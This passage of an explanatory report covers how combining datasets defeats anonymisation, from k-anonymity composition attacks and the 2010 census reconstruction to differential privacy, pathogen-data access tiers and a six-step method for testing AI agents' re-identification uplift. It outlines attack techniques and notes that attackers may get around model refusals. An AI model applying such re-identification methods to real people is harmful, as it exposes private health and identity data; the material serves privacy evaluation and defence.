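| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, for families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening, inside a secure environment |

In a secure environment of this kind, researchers run their programs where the data is held and take away only results that someone has checked. They could train a model there on the most hazardous data but could not remove its weights. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through England's OpenSAFELY.

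The rules would cover only newly created data, regardless of who paid for the research. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them, and scientists could appeal its decisions. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses enforcing the rules through conditions on US research grants and eventually through a mandatory federal regime.

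The levels partly account for combinations. A viral sequence alone falls under BDL-1, but the same sequence with notes on how it affects transmission in humans can fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4. This resembles the old database rule that protected the link between a name and a salary more strictly than the name or the salary alone.

However, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* contains no rule for a collection that is more dangerous than its parts. A hundred BDL-1 files remain BDL-1, and a researcher may combine any number of BDL-0 files without review. The paper does propose software that would flag users who download unusual combinations of datasets, and it suggests that the board specify how much data falls under each level. Setting those quantities may be hard, since the Army never settled how many units a list could name before it became secret. The non-viral measurements that restored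 part of the filtered model's ability would fall under BDL-0, so the scheme would not restrict them.

### Outbreaks, public data and future models

The scheme could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a later post on the same blog, applies it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Many of those studies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

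Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". The blog post argues persuasively in response that nobody knew in January 2020 how significant the outbreak would be, so a panel would have had to decide before it had the evidence. An exemption that took effect automatically when doctors reported a new human pathogen would avoid the delay, but it would open the data when they might also be most useful for misuse.

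Another objection is that much of the data is already public. The authors accept that nobody can withdraw it, so they would regulate only new data. Jassi Pannu, one of the authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". This argument supports the upper levels better than BDL-1, because public databases already hold enough viral sequences to undo filtering cheaply, whereas measurements of new variants take expertise and money to produce. Restricting new sequences could still help with virus families that scientists have barely studied, since models learned little about one family from the others.

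A dataset is also hard to judge before the models that will use it exist. Under the proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting them. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary, and want experiments to test them and the board to revise them regularly. They concede that the scheme would need rethinking if models learned to predict dangerous traits from large volumes of sequences alone. Pannu told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and argued that this is a reason to guard against the worst cases now.

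That is a fair argument for caution, but it does little to help the board decide which data to restrict. The board could later relax a classification that was too strict, but it could not recall data it had already released.

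## Can data be released so that it stays safe when combined?

Publishers can't take back a dataset after releasing it, so its protection has to withstand data that other people publish later. They have mostly relied on removing detail, which often doesn't provide that protection. A method with a mathematical guarantee does better, but it works by making published figures slightly wrong. In June 2026, the US government banned the Census Bureau from using the method.

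### Two hospitals, one patient

k-anonymity is a property of a release in which every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k−1 others. A hospital can achieve it by replacing ages with age bands and shortening postcodes until every patient belongs to a group of at least k people who look alike. The hospital leaves the diagnoses unchanged because researchers need them. Someone who knows a patient's age and postcode can find the right group, but not the right record within it.

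*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes what can happen when two hospitals in the same city independently release anonymised patient records. In a simplified version of its example, an employer knows an employee's age and postcode, and that she recently visited both hospitals. In each release, she is one of a group of four patients.

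| Her group at the first hospital | Her group at the second hospital |
|---|---|
| Flu | HIV |
| HIV | Cancer |
| Diabetes | Fracture |
| Asthma | Migraine |

Both releases meet the standard for k = 4, and each leaves the employer with four possibilities. Only HIV is in both groups. If she went to both hospitals for the same condition, the employer now knows what it is. (She may not have, since people do get asthma and break a leg in the same year.)

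Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of census records, using occupation as the secret instead of a diagnosis. From each collection they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, then anonymised the samples separately with k = 5. In one collection, comparing the groups revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people and narrowed it to four or fewer possibilities for over 60%. In the other, the figures were about 60% and about 95%. The test favoured the attacker, who could always find the right group and knew that a person's occupation was the same in both samples.

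Stricter versions of k-anonymity control the sensitive values too. ℓ-diversity requires these values to vary within each group, and t-closeness requires their distribution in each group to resemble that of the whole file. Both help when everyone in a group has the same sensitive value, such as cancer, which an attacker could learn from a single release. They also made the combination attack less effective, but many people remained exposed, because a person's groups in two releases may still have only one sensitive value in common. Both methods also removed a lot of detail, since larger groups mean vaguer ages and places. In one collection, with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and nearly 1,300 under t-closeness.

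A hospital could check its data against a neighbouring hospital's release before publishing, but not against releases that come later. Ganta and colleagues point out that the designers of k-anonymity never intended it for independent releases about the same people.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis. Let A be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a database into a publication. Let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

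Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If it is 0, the data don't affect how likely any output is, so the publication is useless. If it is 1, changing one person's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose the clinic wants to publish the number of epilepsy patients in postcode 4107. Changing Ruth Adler's record can change the true count by at most one. The clinic adds a random error x, positive or negative, whose probability is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Moving the true count by one then changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. With ε = 1, the average size of the error is 1, and about one count in twenty is off by more than 3. An error that large hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but can make a count of 4 useless.

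Bayes' rule explains why the guarantee holds whatever auxiliary data exists:

odds after the release = odds before × Pr(output if Adler has epilepsy) / Pr(output if she doesn't)

A newspaper story or another hospital's file can change the odds before the release. The worst case is an observer who already knows every record except Adler's. The fraction then compares two databases that differ only in her record, so it cannot exceed e^ε. An observer who knows less may learn more from the release, but only because it contains information about other people. Ganta and colleagues stated more generally that, for small ε, an observer reaches nearly the same conclusions whether or not a person's data went into the analysis, whatever else the observer knows. They proved that this also holds for a common, looser version of the definition that allows a small probability of failure.

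The noise itself has to stay secret. In the earlier XOR example, X was the noise, and Y hid the factory sale perfectly until someone also obtained X.

### How the losses add up

If two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing both outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. One person's record can therefore change this product by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which is e^(ε₁+ε₂). The privacy losses add up, a rule called basic composition.

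Suppose each hospital had published its statistics with ε = 1, and the employer initially thought there was a 1% chance that the employee had HIV, or odds of 1 to 99. Including the employee's records in the two releases can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4. The odds would then be at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

| Releases with ε = 1 | Most they can multiply the odds by | A 1% suspicion becomes at most |
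|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and most observers would learn far less. Still, the bottom row means that ten releases could in principle expose the employee. Differential privacy lets a publisher calculate the worst case, set a limit on total privacy loss and stop releasing data when that limit is reached, but it does not make unlimited combination safe. Nobody tracks the total across all the hospitals in a city, although each hospital can at least say how much its own release adds.

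This limit also applies to every other method. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) note in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that data that can accurately answer an unlimited number of questions is mathematically equivalent to the confidential data.

### Facts about groups

Differential privacy limits only what an observer learns from a person's own record. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the 20,463 people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, gave their race as white alone. A stranger can be 96.7% confident that a resident is white, and could be just as confident if that resident had never filled in the form. Jarmin and colleagues argue that an agency should not count this as a breach, because agencies publish statistics so that people can learn about groups. They would count it as a breach if a table revealed that all ten men of a certain age and ethnicity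 in one postal area have cancer.

That rule makes sense for a statistics office, which could otherwise publish nothing useful. But an accurate guess can harm a person as much as a leaked record. In *AI and Blended Data*, Jagadish gives the example of American lenders, who are not allowed to consider an applicant's race but can predict it from facts they are allowed to use, such as where the applicant worships. Better models make such guesses more accurate, and differential privacy does not prevent them.

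### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Many described a single census block, and some blocks have only one resident. Before compiling the statistics, the Bureau swapped some households' records between places. It considered releasing individual records riskier than releasing tables, so it released only a 10% sample of the records, which identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

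Abowd, Adams and colleagues, most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, showed in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) that the census tables can be turned back into individual records. For example, a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident. One table gives the resident's race as white, another adds that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic, so combining them produces a record that no single table contains.

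For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published total as an equation and used software to search for a set of records that satisfied all of them. In one Alabama block with 16 residents, only one set fits. In that set, the only man aged 67 to 69 is white, and the other five males are Black. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lived there can learn his race from the tables.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for all 308.7 million people. If ages are grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records fits the tables for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, and an attacker can confirm this without confidential data. Those records reproduce the Bureau's file after swapping, which agreed with people's real answers about 96% of the time.

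The researchers attached names using a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. They linked 166 million of these entries to rebuilt records and checked the results against the confidential answers. About 68 million links, or 41%, had the correct person, block, race and ethnicity.

### Was it only guessing?

Critics disputed each step. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues that for over 90% of people, reconstruction amounts to looking up a set of tables. Abowd and colleagues agree that small blocks are easy to reconstruct, but reply that an attack is more worrying if anyone can carry it out.

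Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so a match based on one of them proves little. This is a good objection to claims about exact ages, because the rebuilt records had exact age and every other attribute right for only 47% of people. It is much weaker for age bands, where Abowd and colleagues calculated that any alternative reconstruction could differ from the Bureau's swapped file in at most 20.1% of records.

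The most damaging objection was that guessing could match almost as many records as the Census Bureau's reconstruction. About 78% of people belong to the largest racial or ethnic group in their block. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes how Ruggles and Van Riper used that fact, filled imaginary blocks with random ages and sexes, and matched 41% of records on all five attributes, compared with the Bureau's figure of 45% at the time. Abowd and colleagues say the critics' method inflated the result by letting one common type of record match many people. But their own test supports the objection, because assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block gave 45.9% correct links, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction.

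They answer that an average hides the people who need protection, because guessing the majority works for people who resemble their neighbours and fails for everyone else. They therefore looked at people who differed from the majority in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived where the tables had only one solution. The commercial data listed the correct block for 908,000 of them.

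| Source of race and ethnicity | Links made | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest in the block | 649,000 | 21,000 | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's mix | 649,000 | 136,000 | 20.9% |
| Records rebuilt from the 2010 tables | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% |
| Rebuilt after swapping half of all homes | 485,000 | 371,000 | 76.4% |
| Rebuilt after using the 2020 system | 193,000 | 42,000 | 21.7% |

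The gap between 21% and 95% is convincing evidence that the tables exposed individual answers, but it does not show how well a real attack would have worked. The 908,000 people exclude anyone whose commercial address was wrong, and most commercial entries disagreed with the census on block, sex or age band. An attacker could not have filtered those out so neatly. The paper's headline figure of 3.4 million vulnerable people comes from a test that used the census's own addresses and ages, and even then the researchers correctly linked only 2.3 million of them.

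The critics are right that the national match rate proves little, but the tables did expose people who stood out, as the Bureau says. It is less clear how much harm this could do, since neighbours usually know each other's race. Abowd and colleagues suggest that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. *Escalation of Commitment* replies that the tables on family relationships are not detailed enough to give a unique answer, and that the Bureau has never published such a test.

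### The return of exact numbers

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy. When applied to the 2010 data, it reduced the attack's accuracy on people who stood out to about the level of random guessing, as the last row of the table shows. The system made the data less accurate mainly for small places, which is a problem for anyone studying them. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the rebuilt records agreed with a real one, compared with 76% in blocks of 1,000 or more. Low agreement between individual records is partly the purpose of the system, and totals for larger areas can still be accurate.

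On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must now make figures coarser by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold them only as a last resort. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders read the ban as covering swapping and most synthetic data as well as differential privacy. They said noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to the public.

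That complaint has some merit, but the reconstruction exploited a weakness in exact figures. Suppose a table says that a county has 57 farmers, with 30 in one town and 25 in another, and withholds the figure for the third and last town. Readers can subtract to find that it is 2. To prevent this, the agency must also withhold a second town's figure, but if someone else later publishes that figure, readers can work out the 2 again. The Bureau's acting director said the law still forbids publishing anything that would allow re-identification through reconstruction. Without noise, the Bureau can meet that standard only by publishing less.

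By August 2026, the US Census Bureau had indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of its largest annual household survey. Officials also warned that the last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had no voting-age counts and covered blocks only in some areas. Jarosz told Michigan Public, in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), that neighbourhood data was at risk and that data on rural communities might be impossible to publish.

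### Rewriting free text

Interviews and forum posts have no columns of values to round, but publishers can delete names or have a language model rewrite the text, which may also disguise the author's style. The main problem is that the remaining facts can still identify people. The best systems identified about two-thirds of the people in Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News test and nearly half in Wen and Li's invented interviews, even though a language model had left out names and other obvious identifiers in both. The people in both tests had left an unusually clear public trail, but these 2026 results still suggest that light rewriting offers poor protection.

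Heavier rewriting would change "a children's nurse in Nelson who keeps ball pythons" to "a health worker in Canada who has pets." This protects her better but makes the text useless to anyone studying children's nurses. The rewriter also has to guess which details appear in other data. Applying a guarantee like differential privacy to a single document would require the new text to be almost equally likely whatever the original said, so readers could learn little about the original from it.

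### Synthetic records

Synthetic data consists of records generated by a model that has learned the patterns in real ones. No row has to correspond to a real person, so there may be nobody to re-identify. But a model that fits its data too closely can reproduce an unusual patient's record almost exactly, and that patient could still be re-identified. A publisher can prevent this by training the model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. The privacy guarantee then covers every record the model generates, because further calculation on a protected output cannot recover what the noise hid.

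The 2020 census system, which generates person records from noisy statistics, is a large example. When Abowd and colleagues linked those records directly to the commercial data, without going through tables, only about 22% of the links to people who stood out were correct. This method also loses accuracy for small groups, and a researcher may not know which patterns the model missed. Jarosz and colleagues report that the 2026 order still allows the Bureau to offer synthetic files for testing programs, but not as a final product. Such files suit a researcher who writes a program using invented records and then runs it on the real ones somewhere secure.

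### Keeping the data inside

A secure research environment, like those proposed for pathogen data, releases only results that have been checked. Approved researchers lose no accuracy, but they cannot take a file away and match it with a voter list. Stray copies also do not accumulate the way they did when ICE received the Medicaid file, though the organisation that runs the environment can still misuse the data.

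Results that leave the data centres are still releases, and their privacy losses add up like those of any other release. Researchers also look at the real data many times before deciding what to report, and Jarmin and colleagues describe measuring the privacy loss from this exploration as an open problem. Access is a more immediate problem. Jarosz and colleagues expect the noise ban to push more researchers into the federal data centres, and report worries about fees and logistics at smaller institutions. The ban exempts research papers from those centres, so researchers there may still add noise to their results.

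### Linking without showing names

Two hospitals may want to know which patients they share without showing each other their full lists. The simplest method is to replace each patient's identifying details with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, and compare the codes. Without a secret key, this is weak, because a computer that tries a million codes per second can get through all 1.65 billion American combinations of birth date, sex and ZIP code in under half an hour. A key that only the hospitals know stops outsiders from doing this.

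Exact codes also miss people whose details differ slightly, because "Brandt" and "Brand" produce unrelated hashes. Exact matching had the same problem with the national voter files. Hospitals can instead encode each pair of neighbouring letters, so that similar names share most of their codes. These codes reveal patterns, though, so an encoded name that is as common in the file as Smith is in the population is probably Smith. More elaborate cryptography can compare entries without exposing the codes, but it takes more computing.

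All of these methods protect people during the match, but not afterwards. If the IRS and ICE had used one, the IRS would not have needed to see the names of people it could not match, but ICE would still have received the addresses of the people who matched.

### Data already published

None of these methods protects data that is already public. The 2010 census tables are still available, and Abowd and colleagues have published the programs needed to rebuild all 308.7 million records from them. The Bureau's commercial data matched the census poorly, but someone with a better list of where people lived in 2010 can run the same attack today.

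## How should an evaluation test a combination?

Before a release, publishers usually review their datasets and AI companies usually test their models. Even careful checks can miss the risk of a combination, because publishers rarely try their data with other people's files, and companies rarely test their models with the data an attacker would use.

Aid organisations share data about crises on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a UN site. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs the site, said in 2020 that its staff checked every dataset for personal or sensitive information but did not assess what several datasets could reveal together. Similarly, testing only the model can make it look harmless. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o got no facts right about the participants without web search, but as part of an agent it built detailed and mostly accurate profiles of them.

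An agent can also reveal information through its searches, its stored memory and its messages to other agents, so checking its final answers is not enough. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveyed the benchmarks for privacy in AI agents and found none that runs an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

A test of a combination needs the model, its tools and the data together. It has six steps:

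1. Name the harmful task and the person who would attempt it.
2. List the data that person could get.
3. Choose which combinations to test.
4. Run the task with everything, then again with each component missing.
5. Measure precision, recall and cost in every run.
6. Project the results to a realistic population.

### The task and the attacker

"Re-identification" is too vague to score, so an evaluation should specify the task and the attacker. In an invented example, members of an anonymous epilepsy forum write about their treatment and mention their jobs, house moves and children in passing. A university's alumni magazine prints news that former students send in under their own names. The harmful task is to name the person behind each forum account. The attacker is a blackmailer with a laptop, access to an AI agent and $1,000 to spend.

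The Centre for Humanitarian Data distinguishes four kinds of attack, and the evaluator should choose a measure for each based on the attacker's aim.

| Attack | Humanitarian example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Database cross match | Two aid organisations publish data on the same refugees | Share of people linked correctly |
| Specific individual match | Someone knows when a particular person arrived in a camp | Chance of finding that person |
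| Arbitrary individual match | Someone wants to discredit an organisation by identifying anyone in its data | Chance of at least one provable match |
| Specific group match | Insurgents look for young men of a certain age to recruit | Share of the group found, and number of outsiders wrongly included |

A method that identifies 2% of people is nearly useless for finding one particular person, but in a file of 500 it would identify about 10, which is more than enough for someone who needs a single embarrassing example.

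Attackers also differ in what they already know. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests considering investigative journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and industrial spies. An estranged partner may remember the date of a seizure that no public record mentions, while a blackmailer working through thousands of strangers starts out knowing nothing about them.

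### The data and the test subjects

The same guidance lists sources that an attacker might use, including the electoral roll, the Land Registry, genealogy websites, press archives, social media and anonymised data from other organisations. An evaluator should add anything the attacker would plausibly buy or steal, such as the records of US service members that brokers sold to researchers.

The evaluator also needs subjects whose identities are known, to check the answers. Consenting volunteers leave real traces online, but people who volunteer for a privacy experiment may be less guarded than those who most need protection. Synthetic people can't be harmed, and an evaluator can create thousands of them, but a language model that invents a person may leave clues in a neater pattern than a real person would.

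Synthetic people also can't appear in a model's training data. Using them gives a cleaner test of matching, but it misses the danger Desai and colleagues found, that a model can recognise prolific writers from memory, so a careful evaluator would use both synthetic and real people.

### Too many combinations

Two hundred datasets make 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. At an hour per test, testing every pair would take more than two years, and testing every triple would take about 150 years. The Humanitarian Data Exchange had almost 20,000 datasets in 2020, which make about 200 million pairs.

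Testing every pair of datasets can miss a danger that appears only when three are combined. For example, suppose three files contain the bits X, Y and Z, where X and Y are random and independent, and Z = S XOR X XOR Y. Any two of the files reveal nothing about the secret bit S, but someone with all three can compute it.

The evaluator therefore has to choose, and a sensible way to start is to map the links between datasets, as the Centre for Humanitarian Data did. Master's students at the Technical University of Delft examined possible links among more than 200 datasets about one crisis. They tried database cross matches and specific group matches, and drew a network showing where dense links made disclosure most likely. Carol McInerney, a data fellow at the Centre, then mapped more than 400 datasets from one humanitarian response, linking any two that had column headers in common. She found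 that 377 of them, over 90%, shared information with at least one other dataset.

A filter that lets through over 90% of datasets doesn't save much work. A map of shared fields connects any two files that have a country column, though the connection may be harmless. The number and kind of shared fields are a better guide, so files that share age, sex and district are worth testing before files that share only a country. The map also makes updates manageable. Adding one dataset to 200 creates 200 new pairs, and McInerney was building a tool to show how each new dataset would change the network.

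Header matching fails when two files use different names for the same field, such as "DOB" and "birth_date", though a list of synonyms would fix much of that. The list wouldn't help with datasets that share no fields, which AI can now link. The epilepsy forum and the alumni magazine have no columns, so the map would show no line between them. It also wouldn't have connected LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News comments, which Lermen and colleagues' system matched in large numbers.

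A map suited to AI would connect datasets by the facts a reader could infer from them. A language model could read a sample of each dataset and list those facts, such as employer, town or number of children, and the evaluator could connect datasets whose lists overlap. With 200 datasets, reading a sample of each takes far less work than testing all 19,900 pairs. The connected pairs most worth testing would be those where one dataset has names and the other has information people want to keep private.

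Any such map will miss some dangerous pairs, so the evaluator should also test a random sample of the pairs ruled out. Even if none of 300 random pairs is found to be dangerous, as many as 1% of the rest could still be, or 190 out of 19,000 untested pairs.

### Taking one component away at a time

The definition of combination uplift determines which runs, or arms, the test needs. One arm has every component, and each of the others lacks one. Suppose that 500 volunteers or synthetic people each have a forum account and an entry in the magazine. The evaluator counts how many of them are correctly named in each arm at a precision of at least 95%.

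| Arm | Missing component | People named correctly | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the forum posts | Magazine | 0 | 0% |
| AI with the magazine | Forum posts | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary matching with both | AI | 10 | 2% |
| AI with both | None | 90 | 18% |

Combination uplift = 18% − 2% = 16 percentage points

A review of either dataset alone would have found nothing, even if the reviewer had used the AI. Testing the combined datasets with ordinary software instead of the AI would have exposed only ten people.

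The result is only as reliable as the arm without the AI. If the evaluator spends an afternoon on the ordinary program and a month on the agent, most of the 16 points may reflect the extra effort. The classical attack on Hacker News users was at a similar disadvantage. A specialist should build the ordinary program for this particular task, with a budget similar to the AI's.

The evaluator also has to decide which technology the attacker would otherwise have. If the evaluator compares each new model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could pass every test and still add up to a large danger. AI companies avoid this in biology by comparing new models with the technology of a fixed past year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures one level of help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling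 Policy* (2026) suggests the best AI models of 2023 for a similar comparison. An arm that uses no language model serves the same purpose here.

Removing a component does not work if the agent can find a replacement. An agent with web access might find the alumni magazine online during the run meant to exclude it. The evaluator has to block those pages and then read the agent's logs to check that it did not get the same information elsewhere.

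### Giving the AI a fair chance to succeed

An attacker may try several prompts, pay for more computing or build better tools, so a single careless run will understate the risk. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act. For tests of systemic risks, its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires evaluators to be as skilled as likely misusers at getting the most out of a model, and to give the model tools equivalent to those it will have in real use. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

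An evaluator who wants an upper bound can give the attacking model a correct plan. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) did this in a test of several agents that each held one harmless table.

Evaluators should count refusals separately from failures. GPT-4o refused to build some of Chen and colleagues' profiles, which shows that its safeguards worked but not that it was incapable of building them. An attacker may get around the refusal or switch to an open-weight model that does not refuse. Evaluators should therefore first test a version without safeguards, if the company can provide one, and then the version the public will use.

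An evaluation can also usefully include an arm with the model but without its tools, to measure how much of the uplift comes from the agent software. If most of it does, anyone who builds better software can increase the risk without a new model. To test for links that nobody requested, an evaluator can vary the wording of the task, as Ko and colleagues did in InferLink.

### Reading the results

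With 500 people, the margin of error on the 16-point uplift is about 3.5 points either way. The AI clearly adds something, but an evaluator could not use this test to tell a model with an uplift of 16 points from one with 18.

Precision is hard to measure because it depends only on the few names that an arm proposes. With 90 correct names, the AI can have made at most four mistakes if it is to meet the 95% standard. The ordinary program, with ten correct names, can have made none, because ten out of eleven is only 91%. But even ten out of ten is weak evidence of high precision, because a program that is right 75% of the time would achieve it about once in 18 tries.

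The evaluator should also choose the confidence threshold using a separate group of people. Picking whichever threshold works best on the 500 test subjects would make every arm look better than it is.

The zeros in the table are also consistent with small success rates. If the AI could name 0.6% of people from the forum posts alone, it would still name nobody in a test of 500 about one time in twenty. In a forum of 100,000 members, 0.6% is 600 people. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need to test about 3,000 people and see no successes.

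Cost can change how we interpret all these figures. Suppose the agent costs $2 per person, or $1,000 for the whole test. Each correct name then costs about $11. A specialist who spends 40 hours on the ordinary program at $50 an hour pays $2,000 for ten names, or $200 each. But that program costs almost nothing to run again, whereas the agent costs another $2 for every additional account. A blackmailer with a few hundred targets would choose the agent. Someone with 10 million targets might run the program first and use the agent only on the promising cases.

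### From 500 people to a real forum

The test's 18% recall applies only to people with an entry in the magazine, because everyone in the test had one. Most members of the real forum probably went to another university or to none. If the forum has 50,000 members and the prior match rate (the share with an entry) is 1%, then 500 members have an entry, and at the same recall the AI would correctly name 90 of them. Applying the 18% to all 50,000 members would overestimate this number as 9,000.

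The number of wrong names that would accompany those 90 is unknown, because the test included nobody without a match. Suppose the AI gives a false name to one in 200 of the 49,500 absent members. That adds about 250 wrong names and, by the precision formula for rare matches, reduces precision from 96% to 26%. If the rate is only one in 10,000, which fits the test results equally well, precision is still 91%.

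To tell them apart, the evaluator has to include people who are missing from the magazine. The evaluator would need to test about 30,000 of them and get no false names to be reasonably confident that the rate of false names is below one in 10,000. Recruiting that many volunteers would be hard, so synthetic people are better suited to this test. At $2 each, it would cost $60,000.

The test magazine should also be as large as the real one, because recall falls as the number of candidates grows. An evaluator can run the test with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 entries to measure how quickly performance declines on this task.

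The evaluator still has to estimate the prior match rate. They may be able to survey a sample of forum members, or use the university's share of the adult population as a rough guide. If neither is possible, they should report a range. A single projected number is of little use unless the evaluator states the match rate it assumes.

### The motivated intruder

British organisations already have to use a test of this kind when they want to treat data as anonymous. Under the ICO's guidance, they must ask whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone from the data. This intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet and libraries, and uses techniques such as questioning people who know the target or advertising for information. The tribunal that hears information rights appeals also uses the test.

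The intruder usually starts with no special expertise, but should be more capable when the data is more valuable. For financial records or confidential files, organisations should consider intruders with specialist skills or equipment, and even ones who would commit crimes. Organisations can run the test with their own staff or hire outsiders such as ethical hackers, who may know of datasets and methods that the staff have overlooked.

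This approach has an advantage over working through 19,900 pairs, because the evaluator starts from one release and lets the intruder look for anything else that might help. A good intruder will find the alumni magazine even if no one has listed it.

The guidance lists "AI tools, such as generative AI chatbot tools" among the intruder's obvious sources, so the assumed intruder now has AI, at least in principle. It does not specify which tools, for how long or on what budget, and someone who asks a chatbot a few questions is a much weaker attacker than someone who runs an agent on every record. However, organisations also have to consider cost, time and available technology, and they should take a method more seriously as it becomes cheaper and more practical. An agent that costs at most $4 per attempt is surely cheap enough to take seriously. The guidance has been under review since a new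 data law in June 2025, and the regulator could use the review to say so explicitly.

Older test results may no longer hold. The ICO tells organisations to reassess before they give new recipients access, and when new attacks appear, someone releases a dataset that could be linked, or the purpose of the data changes. It gives the example of a public authority that answered the same request for statistics three years in a row and refused in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to identify them, and news reports had made more information public. A capable new agent is an equally good reason to repeat the test.

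The motivated intruder test has two weaknesses as an AI evaluation. It has no numerical pass mark, only the standard that identification must be "sufficiently remote", so two organisations could reach different conclusions from the same result. And if an intruder succeeds, the test shows that the data are unsafe but not how much the AI contributed. Randomly assigning intruders to work with or without an AI agent would measure that contribution with little extra effort.

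The guidance also excludes educated guesses, because even a correct guess does not necessarily disclose personal data. This is reasonable for a publisher deciding whether data are anonymous. An evaluator assessing harm should still record wrong and uncertain matches, because a blackmailer or a police force may act on them.

### What AI companies test for

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the severe dangers they track in new models. None of the three frameworks examined here has a threshold for re-identification or surveillance.

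The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach, and a second framework, from May 2026, explains how it meets Californian and European rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has three categories of misuse and a section on machine-learning research and misalignment. The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks that every company following it must assess.

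| Document | Dangers with their own category |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
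| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| European Commission | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

The lists may change. In August, OpenAI was reportedly rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

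The omission is mostly deliberate. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social impacts. Under OpenAI's May framework, severe harm includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Naming the members of an epilepsy forum would be terrible for them but would fall far below both thresholds.

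The EU's Code comes closest to covering the danger. Companies must consider possible risks to privacy and the protection of personal data, as well as model abilities that could cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights. If a company concludes that re-identification is a systemic risk, it has to write scenarios, test the model and set criteria for an acceptable level of risk. But to count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A company could reasonably argue that re-identification fails the first condition, because older and smaller models can do some of it.

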